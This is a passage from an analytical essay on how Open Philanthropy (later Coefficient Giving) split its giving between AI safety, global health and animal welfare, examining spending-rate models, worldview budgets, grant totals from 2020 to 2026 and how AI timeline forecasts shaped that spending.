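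| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | about 5% |

The timeline matters most when the problem is hard. With decades to go, donors do best to save until they can afford the steep part of the curve, but with eight years to go they have to try to reach it immediately. Spending mistakes also do more harm when time is short. At medium difficulty, the best plan did 39% better than steady spending of 4% a year if the median was 2030, and 12% better if it was 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were actually spending at most 3% a year, so they concluded that donors were spending too slowly under almost any timeline.

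The direction of that conclusion is more believable than the percentages. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent "at least five minutes" on each, "sometimes no more". One input was an estimate that $32.3 billion was available to effective altruist causes, but more than half of that was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which disappeared within weeks of publication. In this model, a poorer group of donors should spend a smaller fraction of its money each year, because it has further to go before it reaches the steep part of the curve.

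Neither model accounts for a shortage of people. In the discussion of the toy model, one reader objected that Open Philanthropy's spending probably depended on whether it could find good projects, regardless of its timelines. The model's author agreed that the best spending rate might be irrelevant if nobody could spend that much, but replied that it still shows how much capacity to build.

### The mix of work within AI

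The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that some work is better left until late, because it is hard to tell far in advance what a problem will require. Other work is worth more early, including recruiting people who will recruit others, choosing a direction before the field commits to one, and research where each step depends on the one before it. A shorter timeline puts a funder closer to the problem, so the funder should shift money from growing the field towards work by people already in it.

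According to Forethought, detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that already work are most valuable if AI comes soon. Its examples of work that is worth more if AI comes late are talks for school pupils, support for politicians in junior offices and an AI safety field in China, which all take years to produce results. Funders have to start some of this long-term work before they know which timeline is right, because a field that needs 15 years to grow has to be started 15 years before it is needed. It is easier to adjust after preparing for a short timeline that turns out to be wrong, because researchers hired for an emergency that doesn't come can move on to other problems.

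A shorter forecast can sharply reduce the time a funder should devote to recruiting. One version of the toy model used labour in place of money, assuming that the field had 1% of the workers it needed and could grow by 20% a year if people concentrated on recruitment. With a median forecast of 2050, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit until then. That is too extreme to follow, and the author wasn't sure the model handled labour correctly, but a funder that moved its median to 2030 would have to give up most of such a plan.

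Cook and Corlouer found that funders who expect AI soon rarely do best by giving up on that scenario and spending for one where AI takes longer. That choice was best only if the chance of success now was low, large gains were within reach in a few decades, the discount rate was low, and influence either stayed cheap or didn't matter much. They also found cases where donors who expect AI around 2050 should still spend heavily now, because influence over AI developers is essential and will soon become expensive.

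### What other causes are worth if AI arrives soon

Work outside AI also takes different lengths of time to produce benefits. Suppose transformative AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, and the median forecast falls from 30 years away to 10. The chance that a malaria net lasting three years will wear out before AI arrives falls only from 93% to 81%. For a vaccine programme that will start saving lives in 15 years, the chance that AI has not arrived by then falls from 71% to 35%. If transformative AI would either cure the disease quickly or kill the patients, the programme loses half its expected value. The shift within global health therefore resembles the one within AI, away from slow research and institution-building and towards help that arrives within a few years.

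A shorter forecast has a less clear effect on the value of saving a child today. Most of that value lies in the decades the child goes on to live. Saving the child achieves less than donors thought if AI cuts those decades short, and much more if AI brings great wealth and better medicine that the child lives to enjoy.

Any change here can also change AI's share. In the invented example, suppose that shorter timelines also reduce global health's weight by a quarter, from 70 to 52.5. AI's share then rises to 39% if money moves freely, but stays at 24% inside the fixed bucket, because global health's weight doesn't affect how the long-term bucket is divided.

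### The case for separate budgets

These formulas assume that a funder can compare AI, hens and malaria on one scale. Open Philanthropy adopted worldview budgets to avoid having to do that. In Karnofsky's 2016 post, a worldview includes beliefs about how to handle uncertainty as well as beliefs about facts and morality. A person may reject work on the far future because of their view of the moral importance of people who don't exist yet, or because they distrust long chains of speculative reasoning, and the two reasons are hard to separate.

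Open Philanthropy's January 2018 update shows that comparing causes on a common scale can give opposite results depending on the unit, even when the funder's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a funder gives at least a 10% chance to the view that a hen matters at least 1% as much as a person, and otherwise thinks hens don't matter at all. Measured in human lives, a hen is worth at least 0.1% of a person on average, which is enough for cheap hen welfare campaigns to beat almost everything else. Measured in hen lives, a person is worth up to 100 hens on one view and an astronomical number on the other, so the average is astronomical and helping people easily beats helping hens.

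The update also called it question-begging to use a speculative calculation to settle whether such calculations can be trusted. People who favour near-term causes are often suspicious of estimates in which a tiny chance of an enormous future outweighs everything else. If a funder multiplies their view by a probability and adds it to such an estimate, their view is certain to be outweighed.

Karnofsky also argued from fairness. If people with different values agreed on how to use money before they knew which of them would be rich, they would probably promise that whoever got the fortune would fund everyone's main causes up to the point of steeply diminishing returns. If ten times the money does only twice the good, the rich person gives up at most half of what they could have achieved alone, and the others gain a great deal. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this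 to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to split the winnings. The argument is for large funders. Karnofsky didn't think that someone giving $100,000 a year should diversify this way, or someone who was highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

Under Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan, each bucket would judge a grant against the last dollar that bucket would otherwise spend, instead of against a single benchmark for the whole organisation. Open Philanthropy planned to give long-term causes at least half of the capital, partly because of AI. It wrote that if its views on transformative AI were correct, the present was an unusually good time to influence the long-term future. That share therefore already reflected Karnofsky's 2016 forecast that transformative AI could arrive fairly soon, so only later changes in forecasts could justify a larger one.

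Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* weighed larger budgets for near-term causes against holding money in reserve for long-term work. A funder with such a reserve can spend it faster when timelines shorten, without taking money from other causes. Suppose a funder holds $5 billion for near-term causes and $5 billion for long-term work, and spends 4.3% of each per year. If it raises only the long-term rate, to 8.9%, the long-term share of yearly giving rises from half to about two thirds.

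### Fairness agreements

Open Philanthropy intended the buckets to change in response to new evidence. The 2018 update proposed that staff imagine the worldviews as people who can make deals. A long-term worldview and a near-term one might agree that the long-term buckets get more money if the risk of permanent civilisational collapse in the next 100 years seems to go above X%, and that the near-term buckets get more if it seems to go below Y%. Both could want this deal, since each gets more in the situations where its money does the most good by its own standards. Open Philanthropy used the term "fairness agreement" for staff enforcing a deal that the worldviews would have made earlier, when they knew less.

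In an interview published in 2021, Cotra, who had worked on putting these ideas into practice, described three ways to divide the money. A funder can give it all to the worldview under which the most is at stake, which would almost certainly be the long-term one. It can divide the money according to how plausible each worldview is. Or it can use fairness agreements. Her example treats three worldviews as people who each receive a third of the money before they know anything about the world. They then learn that the greatest threat to humanity is an asteroid with a one in ten million chance of killing everyone. It would seem unfair for the long-term worldview to keep its third, because it would gladly have agreed beforehand to give up money in a world this safe in return for more in a dangerous one.

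It is hard to decide what people holding each worldview would have expected before they saw the evidence. Factory farms cause a horrifying amount of suffering, for example, but it is hard to say whether it is more than someone should have predicted at the start of the industrial revolution. Cotra preferred to use what the staff of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy believed when they started around 2010, and to give more to causes that had since surprised them, such as helping hens, which they could do more cheaply than they had expected. She admitted that this was messy. She wanted to mix all three methods, and suggested that perhaps a quarter of the money should follow fairness agreements.

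Cotra also thought the worldviews could make a deal now that gives the long-term one more money if AI risk turns out to be larger or easier to reduce than currently thought. That is close to a rule for responding to timelines, but its effect depends on the period over which risk is measured. If the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving is constant, cutting the median forecast from 30 years to 10 raises the chance of arrival within a century only from 90% to 99.9%, but raises the chance within ten years from 21% to 50%. The shorter forecast would therefore hardly change spending under a deal based on risk over 100 years, like the one in the 2018 update, but would change it a lot under a deal based on risk over ten years.

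### Whether a timeline belongs to a worldview

The date when transformative AI arrives will be the same for people who care about hens, malaria or distant generations, so on the face of it a funder should apply a timeline forecast to every bucket, not only the long-term one. A footnote in the 2018 update supports this. It treats whether animals are conscious as a mainly empirical question, and recommends ordinary probabilities on a common scale for that kind of uncertainty, with separate buckets reserved for deeper disagreements. The organisation also used timelines this way. Cotra recalled that in 2018 and early 2019 staff were working out which worldviews should get most of the planned growth in giving, and that timelines seemed the most urgent of the empirical questions that could affect the answer.

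If a funder applies the same forecast to every worldview, the health bucket should also spend faster. In the example with two $5 billion buckets, both spending rates would rise to 8.9%, total giving would double, and each bucket's share would stay at half. The forecast might also justify funding AI safety under the near-term worldview. Open Philanthropy suggested that such a worldview could count good done within about 50 years, and noted that some work on catastrophic risks might qualify based on its benefits in that period alone.

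Suppose, for illustration, that a programme lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one in ten thousand, and that this would happen ten years from now, when people alive today will have an average of 20 healthy years left. With 8 billion people, the programme saves an expected 16 million years of healthy life. Berger gives a rough bar for global health of $50 per healthy year, so the programme would be worth funding at up to $800 million. If the danger is 40 years away and people will have only five healthy years left by then, the limit falls to $200 million. For someone who cares mainly about the far future, the programme is worth almost the same in both cases, because extinction at either date destroys nearly all of what they value. A shorter timeline can therefore change the near-term case for AI work more than the long-term case.

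The best reason to keep timelines inside a worldview is that people disagree about methods. Someone who prefers near-term causes because they distrust speculative reasoning can consistently distrust Cotra's 2020 forecast too. Nobody can measure the one in ten thousand figure either, and it determines the result. I find this defence reasonable for 2020 but weaker each year after, as more of the evidence came from tests and products that a sceptic could check. It also only justifies giving a forecast less weight, not ignoring it.

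### The objection that fixed shares are inconsistent

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, criticized fixed budgets in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023). Each time a funder chooses a grant in one cause over a grant in another, it reveals something about how it values the two causes. If each cause's budget stays the same from year to year while the opportunities change, those implied values will contradict each other, and the funder will miss shifts in spending that would benefit both causes.

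For example, suppose that moving $1 million from health to AI safety this year would lose 20,000 years of healthy life and fund four more projects. Next year AI safety has fewer good proposals, so moving $1 million back would lose only two projects and gain 30,000 years of healthy life. A funder that makes both moves ends up with two more projects and 10,000 more years of healthy life, without having to decide how many years a project is worth. The objection is hard to escape because it works even if the two worldviews have no common unit.

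Sempere considered two remedies. The funder could allow trades between worldviews, or set a fixed exchange rate between their goals, but the rate would depend on arbitrary things such as which side bargained harder. He preferred that the funder estimate how much it values each outcome, then spend so that the last dollar is worth the same in every cause and year. He conceded that nobody could yet do this well. Estimates were fairly advanced for global health, at an early stage for animals and very rudimentary for speculative long-term work. But he thought better estimates would cost less than $10 million, which is little compared with a fortune in the tens of billions.

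One reply from defenders of worldview budgets was that trades are impossible when every worldview thinks its own cause is always the best use of a dollar. But the example above shows that each side can prefer its own grants every year and still gain by swapping money between years. A better reply was that Sempere's remedy assumes a true exchange rate exists in the donor's mind and can be estimated. A person may instead have several sets of values and no single correct way to combine them, and dividing the money may reasonably represent how such a person decides.

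Open Philanthropy's plan was also more flexible than the version Sempere criticised, as he acknowledged. Besides trades between worldviews, it included an "outlier opportunities" principle. The funder should take an opportunity to do a huge and unusual amount of good by one worldview's standards if that means giving up only a modest and ordinary amount by another's. In the example from Open Philanthropy's update, an exceptional medical grant does 1,000 times as much good per dollar as other health grants, but less than half as much as campaigns for hens on a scale that counts both people and hens. The update favoured funding it anyway. The same principle would let an exceptional AI grant draw on money meant for health. Sempere found the principle inelegant and thought that consistent values across causes would work better. He also pointed out that allowing trades helps only if they take place.

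Shorter timelines make some of these trades harder. If the AI bucket borrows from the health bucket now, a promise to repay in 20 years is worth little to health when the forecast behind both buckets is transformative AI in ten. Swaps over a year or two still work, as do deals that give more to AI if timelines prove short and more to health if they prove long. But a funder has to set the terms of that second kind of deal before the evidence comes in, because afterwards one bucket would be certain to lose by it. The 2018 update gave no values for X and Y, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it was still "quite unsettled" about how to identify such deals.

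## What Open Philanthropy spent on AI

Open Philanthropy's yearly giving grew about fivefold from 2020 to 2025, to more than $1 billion. AI's share of that growth is harder to measure. The organisation's annual reviews for 2020 to 2023 describe AI grants but don't give a total, and the totals it published for 2024 and 2025 seem to cover more kinds of work than outsiders' totals for earlier years.

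### Total giving

Open Philanthropy's total giving was over $200 million in both 2019 (Karnofsky, 2020, *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*) and 2020 (Karnofsky, *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*). It doubled to over $400 million in 2021, according to *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (Karnofsky and Berger), which also announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations, up from $100 million. Growth like this in other causes can lower AI's share of the total even when AI grants are growing. For example, a $50 million AI budget would be a quarter of a $200 million total but an eighth of a $400 million one.

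By 2023 the total was over $750 million. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) gives no total for 2024, but other figures suggest about $650 million. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50% from 2024. If the 2025 total was close to $1 billion, the 2024 total was at most about $670 million.

Funding from donors other than Good Ventures points to a similar total for 2024. It more than doubled in 2025 to over $200 million, so it was probably about $100 million in 2024. Berger put those donors' share of 2024 funds at about 15%, which implies a total of roughly $670 million. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025), a memo from the charity Giving What We Can, gives a figure of over $600 million, which a reader discussing the memo took to mean between $600 million and $700 million. Total giving therefore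 seems to have fallen in 2024, unless the 2023 figure counted some money differently.

### AI giving year by year

The best evidence for the years before 2024 comes from outsiders' tallies of Open Philanthropy's public grants database. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post updated in January 2025, counts about $336 million for AI safety out of roughly $2.8 billion given since 2017, or 12%. Its figure for 2023 is about $46 million. The count covers work on extreme risks from advanced AI and leaves out topics such as privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. About 30% of all Open Philanthropy's giving through 2022 went to longtermist causes, so AI safety received very roughly two fifths of its longtermist giving.

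*Open Philanthropy's AI grants* adds up the grants that the database lists under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" for each year from 2015 to 2021 and fits a straight line to the totals. The line rises by about $9 million a year and, if extended, reaches $105 million in 2025 and $170 million in 2030. It predicts single years poorly, because it accounts for only 40% of the variation between years.

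Open Philanthropy gave an average of about $31 million a year for AI from 2015 to 2021, or a little under $220 million in all. This average can still be calculated from the line, because a line of this kind always passes through the average of its data. The projections assume inflation of 1.75% a year, and removing it reduces the $105 million for 2025 to about $96 million in 2020 prices. The line rises by $9.3 million a year, so its value seven years earlier, in 2018, the middle of the period, is about $31 million.

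The organisation's own figures start in 2024. Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building that year, and $351 million in 2025. Field-building here means training and recruiting people, and supporting the organisations they join.

| Year | Total giving | Source of the total | AI giving | Source and definition of the AI figure | AI's share |
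|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over $200M | Karnofsky: grants recommended | no yearly figure | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*: average share since 2017 | about 12% on average |
| 2021 | over $400M | Karnofsky and Berger: grants recommended | no yearly figure | same as 2020 | about 12% on average |
| 2022 | over $650M | Berger: grants recommended | no yearly figure | same as 2020 | about 12% on average |
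| 2023 | over $750M | Berger: annual giving | about $46M | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*: AI safety grants in the public database | about 6% |
| 2024 | about $650M | estimate from Coefficient Giving and Berger: includes other donors' money | $168M | Coefficient Giving: commitments to technical safety, security and field-building | about 26% |
| 2025 | over $1bn | Coefficient Giving: includes other donors' money | $351M | same as 2024 | about 35% |

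Most of the apparent quadrupling of AI's share between 2023 and 2024 comes from the change of definition. A count posted with *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts AI spending in 2024 at $63.6 million, about 10% of the total, while the organisation's own figure is 26%. The outside counts suggest that AI's share rose from about 6% to 10% in 2024, and the organisation's figures show a further rise in 2025, but the two series can't be reliably combined.

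### What grew in 2025

AI's share of spending can be compared directly only for 2024 and 2025. AI received $168 million of $650 million in 2024, or about 26%, and $351 million of $1 billion in 2025, or about 35%. Coefficient Giving also reports that technical AI safety funding rose from $46 million to $157 million, with more than 200 grants in 2025, and that its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million.

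| Work | 2024 | 2025 | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46M | $157M | 7% | 16% |
| AI security and field-building | $122M | $194M | 19% | 19% |
| Biosecurity | $30M | $65M | 5% | 7% |
| Everything else | about $452M | about $584M | 70% | 58% |
| Total | about $650M | about $1,000M | 100% | 100% |

Nearly all of the increase in AI's share came from technical safety. Combined spending on security and field-building grew by about 59%, only slightly faster than total giving, so its share hardly changed. If a new forecast had made all AI work look more valuable, spending might have risen more evenly. The concentration in technical safety suggests that something specific to that field had held spending back. Berger had said that the pace of spending in 2024 was too slow, which he blamed on hiring difficulties and earlier disappointing results.

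Combined spending on global health, farm animals and other causes also rose, by about $130 million. AI could therefore gain a larger share without a cut in that combined budget, although individual programmes may have lost money. Some of the $130 million may also have gone to AI, because it is unclear where the organisation counts its AI policy grants.

### How rough the shares are

If the 2024 total was between $600 million and $700 million, AI's share was between 24% and 28%. The 2025 total of "over $1 billion" could mean $1.1 billion, which would lower that year's share to 32%. AI's share still rose within these ranges, since the highest share for 2024 is below the lowest for 2025.

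The $168 million and $351 million may not include AI policy grants, in which case AI's true share was higher in both years. Coefficient Giving doesn't mention policy in its description of those sums, and Berger described the AI governance and policy team separately from the technical one, with its own request for proposals. The governance and policy team supported work on national laws, international coordination and self-governance by companies.

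*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grantseekers and funders in the field, counts 226 grants worth about $400 million in 2025. It draws on two of Coefficient Giving's public lists, one for AI and one for opportunities across catastrophic risks. The total is about $50 million more than the organisation's own figure and would put AI's share at 40%. Some of the difference may be AI policy, but the second list could also include work on other risks. The true amount could be higher still, because the count leaves out unpublished grants.

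AI's share of the total also depends on money from other donors, some of whom fund only one cause. For example, a pooled fund against lead poisoning raised $104 million from several donors to spend over four years. Such money raises the total but is weak evidence of how Good Ventures chose to divide its own. If Good Ventures supplied all the AI money, AI received about 30% of its giving in 2024 and 44% in 2025. Those figures are upper limits, since other donors may have paid for some AI grants.

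Grants that last several years distort the yearly figures too. In 2021 the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in Berkeley, received $11 million to spend over five years. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts all of it in 2021, although the centre could spend about $2 million a year until 2026. A fall in recorded AI grants therefore needn't mean that researchers had less money.

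Large grants were also few. The same count gives an average AI safety grant of $1.67 million but a median of about $257,000, and the average implies about 200 grants since 2017. Open Philanthropy made more technical safety grants than that in 2025 alone, at an average of less than $800,000. The rapid growth in 2025 therefore came from many more grants, whereas in earlier years a few decisions could shape the year's spending.

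The total for AI spending can depend heavily on whether it includes grants to groups such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Karnofsky listed CSET among the main AI grantees of 2020, and Karnofsky and Berger did so again for 2021. CSET studies subjects such as export controls on computer chips, so a count of AI grants would include its funding, but a strict count of safety research might not. The date of a large renewal to a group like this can also make spending look high one year and low the next.

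### How the public record became incomplete

Outsiders tracking Open Philanthropy's spending depended on its grants database, which never listed every grant. Under an older policy, *Our process for publishing grant pages*, staff first considered whether to publish a page for a grant. If so, the communications team drafted the text and the grant's investigator approved it. Publication could then wait until the grantee made its own announcement or staff worked through a backlog. A count made in January would therefore probably miss many grants from the previous autumn.

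Open Philanthropy's database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, because the organisation didn't want to take undue credit for their giving. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money in 2024 and about 20% in 2025, so the database became less complete. In March 2025 Berger called it "increasingly inaccurate" as a picture of the organisation's work. By then it almost duplicated Good Ventures' own database, and Berger wrote that the organisation might stop using it.

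Each of the organisation's funds now has its own list of grants. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, these lists include the vast majority of grants, usually within a few months. Some entries combine several similar grants, so the number of grants is less reliable than the amount. In rare cases the organisation keeps a grant private because publishing it could endanger the grantee or make the work much less effective, especially in a sensitive political or legal setting. AI policy is an obvious candidate for such omissions, although the organisation doesn't name the causes affected.

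These gaps led one outside analysis to the wrong conclusion. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) combined several funders' records and at first reported that effective altruist grantmaking had declined steadily since 2022. A reader then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The author added estimates for missing grants and figures from other funders, then withdrew the conclusion and warned that 2024 and 2025 were no longer comparable with earlier years. *EA Grants Database*, a website that gathers similar records, at first showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September 2025, although the organisation's farm animal page listed newer ones. The site's developer has since corrected this.

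The public records are still useful for comparing causes within one period, as long as the gaps are similar for each. In a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants, *Historical EA funding data* found more money for AI than in the previous five years or so, and about the same amount for other catastrophic risks. It inferred that AI's growth had come from extra money or from causes outside catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy's own figures for 2025 fit this, with biosecurity grants more than doubling alongside AI grants.

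### Growth, a plateau and growth again

The longest official comparison covers the whole catastrophic risks portfolio. Its grants grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, according to Berger. Total giving roughly tripled over the same period, so the portfolio's share must have at least doubled. ChatGPT came out too late to affect most of those grants.

The share of this growth that went to AI is unknown, because the portfolio also paid for biosecurity and recruitment. According to Berger, the results of the portfolio's open calls for applications included scholarships, support for university organisers, translations of effective altruist writing and AI alignment projects. Some of the people supported later worked on AI, but spending on things like translations is hard to count as spending on AI safety research.

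Berger said in 2023 that Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risk spending "hasn't increased much yet", because the organisation had paused new commitments and was short of staff. It aimed to roughly double this spending over the next few years if staff could find good enough grants. Spending on AI and biosecurity together more than doubled from $198 million in 2024 to $416 million in 2025. The trend in grants through 2021 projected $105 million for all AI work in 2025, but technical safety alone received about one and a half times that.

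Coefficient Giving's AI funding grew even faster in 2026. It committed $352 million to AI in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and expected the year's commitments to exceed $1 billion, about three times the 2025 amount and six times the 2024 amount. In March, it had written that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could use more money later.

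Some of this money will pay for work in later years. The 2026 commitments include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Spreading those two grants evenly over their terms would lower the 2026 figure by about $80 million. The organisation also approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group. More than half of the catastrophic risk grants over $20 million that it has made date from 2026.

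AI's share almost certainly rose again. If AI receives $1 billion in 2026, spending on everything else would have to roughly triple from its 2025 level, to nearly $1.9 billion, to keep AI's share at 35%. Coefficient Giving says its giving to global health and farm animals is also growing significantly, and biosecurity had already received more than $150 million that year. Neither is evidence of growth on that scale across all other causes.

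### What the timing shows about forecasts

Open Philanthropy's AI spending was already growing before 2022, so public excitement about ChatGPT can't have caused that early growth. Its staff's early forecasts may be one reason for it.

But the forecasts changed too late and too little to account for most of that growth. Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, when the period was nearly over. With a 2% discount rate, the simple rule for spending rates gives a best rate of about 4.3% a year when the median is 30 years away and 5.9% when it is 18 years away. That increase of a little over a third is far less than sevenfold.

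The 2018 plan to give long-term causes at least half of the capital explains the growth better. Berger attributes the growth in 2022 to grantmaking areas that had matured enough to absorb more money. Early AI forecasts may have helped shape the plan, but spending could have risen later without any further change in those forecasts.

The pattern reversed in 2023. AI researchers' median forecast was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey, and public interest in AI rose sharply, but catastrophic risk grants hardly grew. If forecasts affected spending, they did so after a delay. Open Philanthropy's AI spending doubled three years after Cotra's update. Assets, staff and the number of good proposals also changed during those years, which makes the influence of forecasts hard to detect.

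In March 2025, Berger wrote that timelines seemed to have shortened and that a central open question was whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster. A major consideration was whether staff could find enough cost-effective work to fund. The technical safety team had an open request for proposals at the time and planned to give out at least $40 million, "potentially significantly more". By the end of the year, technical grants had reached almost four times that minimum.

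The reasons for this rise are only partly about when transformative AI will arrive. Coefficient Giving explains that better AI models had made experimental safety research easier, so a shortage of money and people now limited progress more than a shortage of research ideas did. A funder who expected transformative AI in 2060 could accept that argument and spend more on technical safety. Advances in AI both shortened forecasts and gave researchers better systems to study, so the 2025 rise in spending fits both explanations equally well. Biosecurity grants grew slightly faster than AI grants that year, so the growth was not limited to AI, although advances in AI may also have made engineered pandemics seem more likely.

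Forecasts have a larger role in Coefficient Giving's stated reasons for giving more and faster in 2026. The first reason is that transformative AI could arrive within a few years. One of its teams plans specifically for this possibility, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates. The second reason is a possible wave of new donors, which makes it useful to expand organisations now so that they can spend the new money well. The head of the grantmaking team added that most of the team's work would be worth doing even if AI took much longer to arrive, so shorter timelines may have affected the timing and size of many grants more than what was funded.

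## How Open Philanthropy revised its split between causes

The plateau in catastrophic risk grants followed two financial shocks in 2022. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants in that portfolio, raised its standards, and then spent about a year reconsidering how much money each portfolio should get. It published its conclusions in March 2024, and forecasts of AI's arrival were only a small part of the reasoning it gave.

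### The shocks of 2022

Open Philanthropy began 2022 with a plan to double its giving that year and triple it by 2025. The stock market then fell, and by July Open Philanthropy's available assets were about 40% lower than at the end of 2021, according to *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022). By December they were down by almost half, and in the next annual review Berger no longer set a goal for 2024 or 2025.

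Outsiders had trouble judging how much money was left. Karnofsky said press reports understated it, partly because they left out money already in foundations. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, a forum post that compares the organisation's giving with estimates of Moskovitz's wealth, quotes Moskovitz as saying that Bloomberg's estimate was close but left out about $3 billion in foundation assets. The Forbes estimate was about half of Bloomberg's.

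FTX collapsed in November. Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX and had never received any from it, so the collapse didn't reduce Open Philanthropy's assets. But the FTX Future Fund had supported many of the organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) reports that the fund was expected to supply as much as 40% of all effective altruist grants to longtermist causes that year.

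| Date | Available assets compared with the end of 2021 | What Open Philanthropy decided |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | about 40% lower | Give GiveWell's charities $350 million that year, not the planned $500 million |
| November 2022 | no figure | Pause most longtermist commitments |
| January 2023 | almost half lower | Raise the bar for longtermist grants |
| October 2023 | about a third lower | Give GiveWell's charities $300 million over three years |
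| March 2024 | about a quarter lower | Double catastrophic risk spending over a few years, if enough grants clear the bar |

### The pause and the new bar

In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Karnofsky (2022) announced a pause on most new commitments for AI, biosecurity and longtermist community-building. Staff could still make urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear a higher funding bar, and Open Philanthropy would honour its existing promises. Karnofsky expected the bar to rise because more organisations would now apply, there was less capital, and the field was growing anyway. The pause ended around the turn of the year.

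Readers disagreed about whether FTX's collapse called for more spending or less. One argued that it had left behind projects that trusted people had already vetted and started, which Open Philanthropy had long said were scarce. Another replied that FTX had approved those projects when money was plentiful, so many of them might not deserve support now. Open Philanthropy's own standards had loosened for the same reason. It had helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, while FTX was making huge commitments. Berger later wrote that the grant would not meet the new bar, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell.

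To set that bar, staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some from funders linked to FTX, by asking which of any two grants they would make if they could make only one. Karnofsky then merged the teams' lists and divided the result into tiers, as he describes in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023). Grantmakers were to fund anything at least as good as tier 4, and tier 5 under certain conditions, such as when a grant would take little time to investigate.

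About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy granted in those 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70% for tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% of the money would pass under the new rules. One reader counted 142 public grants in the period, worth about $235 million, so at that rate the new bar would have excluded roughly $105 million. These percentages depend heavily on a few decisions, because ten grants made up more than half of the money and one grant to CSET made up a sixth.

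When another reader asked whether the bar had doubled or tripled, Karnofsky had no good answer. Staff had ranked longtermist grants because they found them very hard to quantify, and a ranking doesn't show how much better one grant is than another.

### A horizon of decades

To decide how much the organisation could afford to spend each year, Karnofsky assumed that longtermist work would end up with 30–50% of all available capital, and estimated the yearly spending that would use up this money in 20 to 50 years. The table extends his figures to shorter periods, assuming that investments return 5% a year after inflation and that spending stays level.

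| Years until the money runs out | Yearly spending as a share of starting capital |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 50 | 5.5% |
| Never | just under 5% |

Karnofsky thought the choice between a 20-year and a 50-year spending horizon made little difference. It changes yearly spending by less than half, while raising the longtermist share of capital from 30% to 50% increases it by two thirds. But a ten-year horizon would require more than twice as much yearly spending as a 50-year one, and a five-year horizon about four times as much.

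Spending under the new bar was lower than any figure in the table. Karnofsky wrote that spending could roughly double before it would use up the capital in about 20 years, which implies a rate of about 4% a year. At that rate, a fund that earns 5% a year never runs out. For Cotra's 2022 forecast, the simple rule for spending rates gives about 6% a year, or about 1.5 times what Open Philanthropy was planning to spend.

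Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, a reader who works on AI risk, asked why the organisation wasn't considering spending at least its AI money within five to ten years, given how far many forecasts had shortened. Karnofsky replied that a faster pace would not obviously be right even if the median forecast for transformative AI were well under 20 years away. He said funders might want extra money for a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when they would understand the situation much better. He added that even a 10–25% chance of a longer timeline was some reason to hold money back. Cook, whose model with Corlouer had favoured faster spending, agreed with him about crunch time.

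The chance of a longer timeline justifies only modest saving. Suppose a funder divides its money between the next decade and the one after, and the later decade matters only if AI hasn't arrived by then. If returns are logarithmic and there is a 25% chance that AI takes that long, the funder does best to save a fifth of its money for the later decade. If the chance is 10%, it does best to save a tenth or less. The case for slow spending therefore depended mostly on the value of money in a crunch time, and on Karnofsky's judgement that existing opportunities weren't strong enough to justify a lower bar. He reached that judgement by looking over the ranked list, without a formal estimate.

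### The AI Worldviews Contest

The planned pace looks less odd given what some of Open Philanthropy's staff believed about AI. Less than two weeks after the pause began, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022) invited outsiders to challenge the organisation's arguments. The contest replaced a much larger one that the Future Fund had been running.

Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for essays on either the probability that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by January 2043, or the probability that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI, if AGI arrived by 2070. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Judges based two thirds of an essay's mark on how far it changed their beliefs,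 and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

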